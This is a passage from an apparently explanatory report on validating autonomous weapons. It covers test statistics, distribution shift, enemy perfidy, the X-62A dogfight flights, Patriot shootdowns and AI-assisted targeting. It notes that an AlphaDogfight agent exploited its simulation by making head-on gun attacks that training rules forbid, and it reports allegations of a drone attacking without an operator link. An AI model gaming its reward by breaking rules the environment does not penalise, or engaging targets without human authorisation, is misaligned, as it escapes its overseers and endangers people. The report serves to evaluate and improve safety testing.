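| Correlation within a scene, ρ | Equivalent independent trials | Failure rate that a clean record can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
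| 0.1 | 2,750 | about 1 in 920 |
| 0.5 | 594 | about 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 300 | about 1 in 100 |

If the robot never fails, testers cannot estimate ρ from the results and have to assume a value. The safest assumption is that each scene counts once. The same caution applies to the thousands of variants that the REBAR software can generate from one description. The settings listed for the 215 configurations are four directions of approach, two levels of concealment, three densities of civilians and three distances to civilians. These make only 72 combinations, so the configurations must also differ in some unlisted way, and many must share most of their settings.

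The trials also have to resemble real use. Suppose 1 per cent of the encounters at the gate involve tractors, which the simulator lacks, and the robot wrongly fires in a tenth of them. Its overall rate of wrongful firing is then at least one in 1,000, ten times the claimed limit, even if it passed every simulated trial. More trials in the same simulator would not reveal this.

Every change to the policy reopens the question of whether it will hold fire outside training. If developers find a failure, retrain the policy on it and repeat the same 30,000 trials, a clean record is mainly evidence that the policy has learned those trials. They need to test it on scenes that they did not use to fix the failure. The problem is worse for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, because its policy soon differs from the one that passed the tests. Lawyers have proposed repeated legal reviews of such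 weapons during service, but a review can be no better than the trials it is based on. If a policy must hold fire reliably, it is simpler to stop it learning before the tests begin.

Testers can also search for situations that make the policy fail. This finds faults much faster than random trials, but it gives no failure rate because the testers chose the situations, so they need random trials too.

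### When the world differs from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that validation can create such a shift. In their hypothetical example, developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustments improves its results there and may make it worse in the tropics, even though its training included the tropics. Experiments on image recognition support the general concern. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for ImageNet, a standard benchmark, following the original method as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures.

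A shift in conditions does not automatically make a system more cautious. The sensor at the gate is right 95 per cent of the time, and 2 per cent of cars are hostile. After three independent alarms, the probability p that the car is hostile is 0.993, and the robot fires. If dust raises the false-alarm rate from 5 to 15 per cent and the software still uses the old rate, the true p after three alarms is 0.84, but the robot still calculates 0.993. About one in six of the cars it fires on would then be harmless, compared with one in 141 before. The firing rule is unchanged, and a test in clear air would not have revealed the problem.

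A learned policy may also stop holding fire in a new place if its restraint depends on cues that are missing there. Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, concluded that reinforcement learning did not generalise to situations unlike those in training, such as new goals or a changed team. Methods have improved since, but no published experiment appears to have measured how much of the restraint a weapons policy learned in one setting remains in another.

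That experiment would be a small extension of the simulated checkpoint. After training, researchers would change one thing at a time, such as dust, a new type of vehicle, a different share of attackers or slower sensors, and plot wrongful and missed engagements against the size of the change. A gradual rise in missed engagements would suggest that the policy becomes more cautious as conditions become less familiar. A sudden rise in wrongful engagements would be a reason not to use it in those conditions.

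### When an opponent imitates protected people

Unlike the weather, an enemy reacts to a robot. If a system reliably spares ambulances, an enemy has a motive to disguise an attack as an ambulance. Similar tactics predate autonomous systems. According to CNA (2018), during the 2003 invasion Iraqi forces misused protected symbols such as the Red Crescent, used human shields and put military equipment in protected places, and the Fedayeen Saddam fought without uniforms.

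Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy's trust in a legal protection with the intent to betray it. Its examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Ruses such as camouflage and decoys remain lawful. It is less clear whether deceiving a machine can count as perfidy. The Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study of international law in cyberspace, records a split on a similar question. Most of its experts thought that deceiving a computer system could count as perfidy, while others thought that a person had to be deceived.

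A side willing to break the ban can still do so, but its violation does not remove the protection of real civilians. A system that responds to one false ambulance by firing on the next real one would therefore commit a wrong of its own. Even if only one ambulance in ten were false, the cost formula alone could allow fire at a highly valuable site, but the floor on p prevents this.

A trick that deceives one soldier may fail with the next, but one that deceives a robot will probably deceive every robot running the same software until developers retrain it. Retraining on attacks that used fake ambulances may then teach the policy that ambulances are usually hostile, because real ambulances that drive through without incident leave few records, as held shots do. Developers therefore need to add records of real ambulances in realistic numbers.

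A barrier or a search by people lets the robot hold fire without letting a fake ambulance through, as with unfamiliar vehicles. Tests should therefore include opponents who adapt, and should report both whether the robot holds fire and what happens next.

### Learned agents in a real aircraft

The best-known flight tests of a learned combat policy took place in 2023, when DARPA and the US Air Force flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights. They followed the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest held in 2020. The program that won those trials often attacked head-on with its gun, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The simulation did not penalise such attacks.

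In the air, the agents could collide with another aircraft, and they had to respect the limits that protect human pilots in practice fights. DARPA and the Air Force reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Officials said the flights followed safety and training rules and that the safety pilots on board never had to switch the agents off during the dogfights.

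This is encouraging because it suggests that a policy trained in simulation can stay within a clear limit in a real aircraft. The public evidence is thin, though, and comes from the organisations that ran the tests. They do not appear to have published how often an agent came close to breaking a rule, or how much of the good behaviour came from the policy rather than the safety software around it. If each flight counted as one trial, 21 flights without a violation would rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent. Even that overstates the evidence, since the engineers kept changing the software between flights.

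The tests also did not involve doubt about a target. The agents faced one opponent, whose identity everyone knew, and fired no live weapons. Instruments can measure whether aircraft keep a minimum distance, but not whether the car at the gate carries a family.

### The Patriot shootdowns and later incidents

Automated weapons that follow written rules have a longer record. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado that the system had classified as an incoming missile. Both crew died. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18C, whose pilot also died.

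In the second case, according to CNA, two Navy jets were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An E-3 early warning aircraft was tracking them as friendly, but the Patriot system listed them as unknown and did not link its tracks to the E-3's. The Patriot then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. The operator ordered the firing units into operate mode without examining the track, and a few seconds later the system fired automatically.

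A later Pentagon advisory panel counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties against nine missile attacks on the areas Patriot defended. If each sortie passed a battery once and the software mistook one in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so p for a track labelled as a missile would be about 0.69. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, about three in ten of the tracks labelled as missiles can therefore be friendly aircraft, even if the classifier seems almost perfect in tests.

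CNA stresses that Patriot was automated and not autonomous. It followed criteria that engineers had written, and they could read those criteria afterwards and correct them. A learned policy might make the same error for reasons spread over millions of parameters. Several lessons still carry over:

- Information that favoured restraint existed but did not reach the decision. A policy cannot hold fire because of a friendly label that it never receives.
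- The operator was a weak safeguard. A person who approves whatever the machine has labelled adds no evidence, and the calculation for referral then has to treat a referral as little better than a shot.
- The state into which people switch a system matters. Once it was in operate mode, the battery needed no further decision to fire, so a few seconds of inaction led to a launch and not to a hold.

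Much of the fault lay outside the battery. CNA lists the lack of agreed corridors for returning aircraft and the failures to build a common picture of the airspace and to tell higher commanders about the engagement. The same report gives another example of how judging a weapon by itself can mislead. A study of operations in Afghanistan found that armed drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, although the drones had good cameras and precise weapons. The analysts blamed complicated command arrangements and poor sharing of information, and warned that the finding was specific to that time and place.

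Friendly aircraft are at risk even when people decide whether to fire. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the ship. The case shows that a ship with modern sensors and a trained crew can still mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, but it is not evidence about learned policies.

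### What is confirmed about AI-assisted targeting

As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no official record of a trained policy deciding by itself to fire in combat. Reports about software that helps people choose targets are more common, and they mix confirmed facts with allegations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list more than 20 military systems with AI features, but they drew the list from public reports. They describe autonomous targeting in some of these weapons, such as Russia's Lancet drone, only as reported.

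| System | What officials have confirmed | What remains alleged or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, United States | Image recognition helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, with people checking the results | How often its suggestions were wrong in use |
| Lavender, Israel | The military uses a database to cross-check intelligence on suspected militants | That it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects, with errors in about one case in ten and checks as short as 20 seconds |
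| Kargu-2 drone, Libya, 2020 | Its maker sells it with image recognition | That it attacked retreating fighters without a link to an operator, as a UN panel reported in 2021 |

The claims about Lavender come from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whom the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call interviewed in 2024. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. If the officers' error figure is right, p was about 0.9 for a person on the list before any human check, which is below the 0.952 threshold in the gate example. The public evidence does not show how much the human checks added, which is the central question.

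The Kargu-2 report is weaker evidence than many headlines suggested. The UN panel described the drones as programmed to attack without a data connection, but it did not establish that one had chosen a human target in that mode or killed anybody. The manufacturer denied that the drone attacks people without an operator's decision. The lack of an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, which *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) also notes, prolongs the dispute.

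Officials expect the use of such systems to grow quickly. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Senator Joni Ernst, who said at a hearing on 19 May 2026 that the budget of the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was going from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. She also said the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate". She did not allege that any system had fired wrongly.

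None of the public accounts gives verified outcomes for both the people and objects the software marked and those it passed over, so outsiders cannot calculate how often these systems lead to wrongful engagements or miss real targets.
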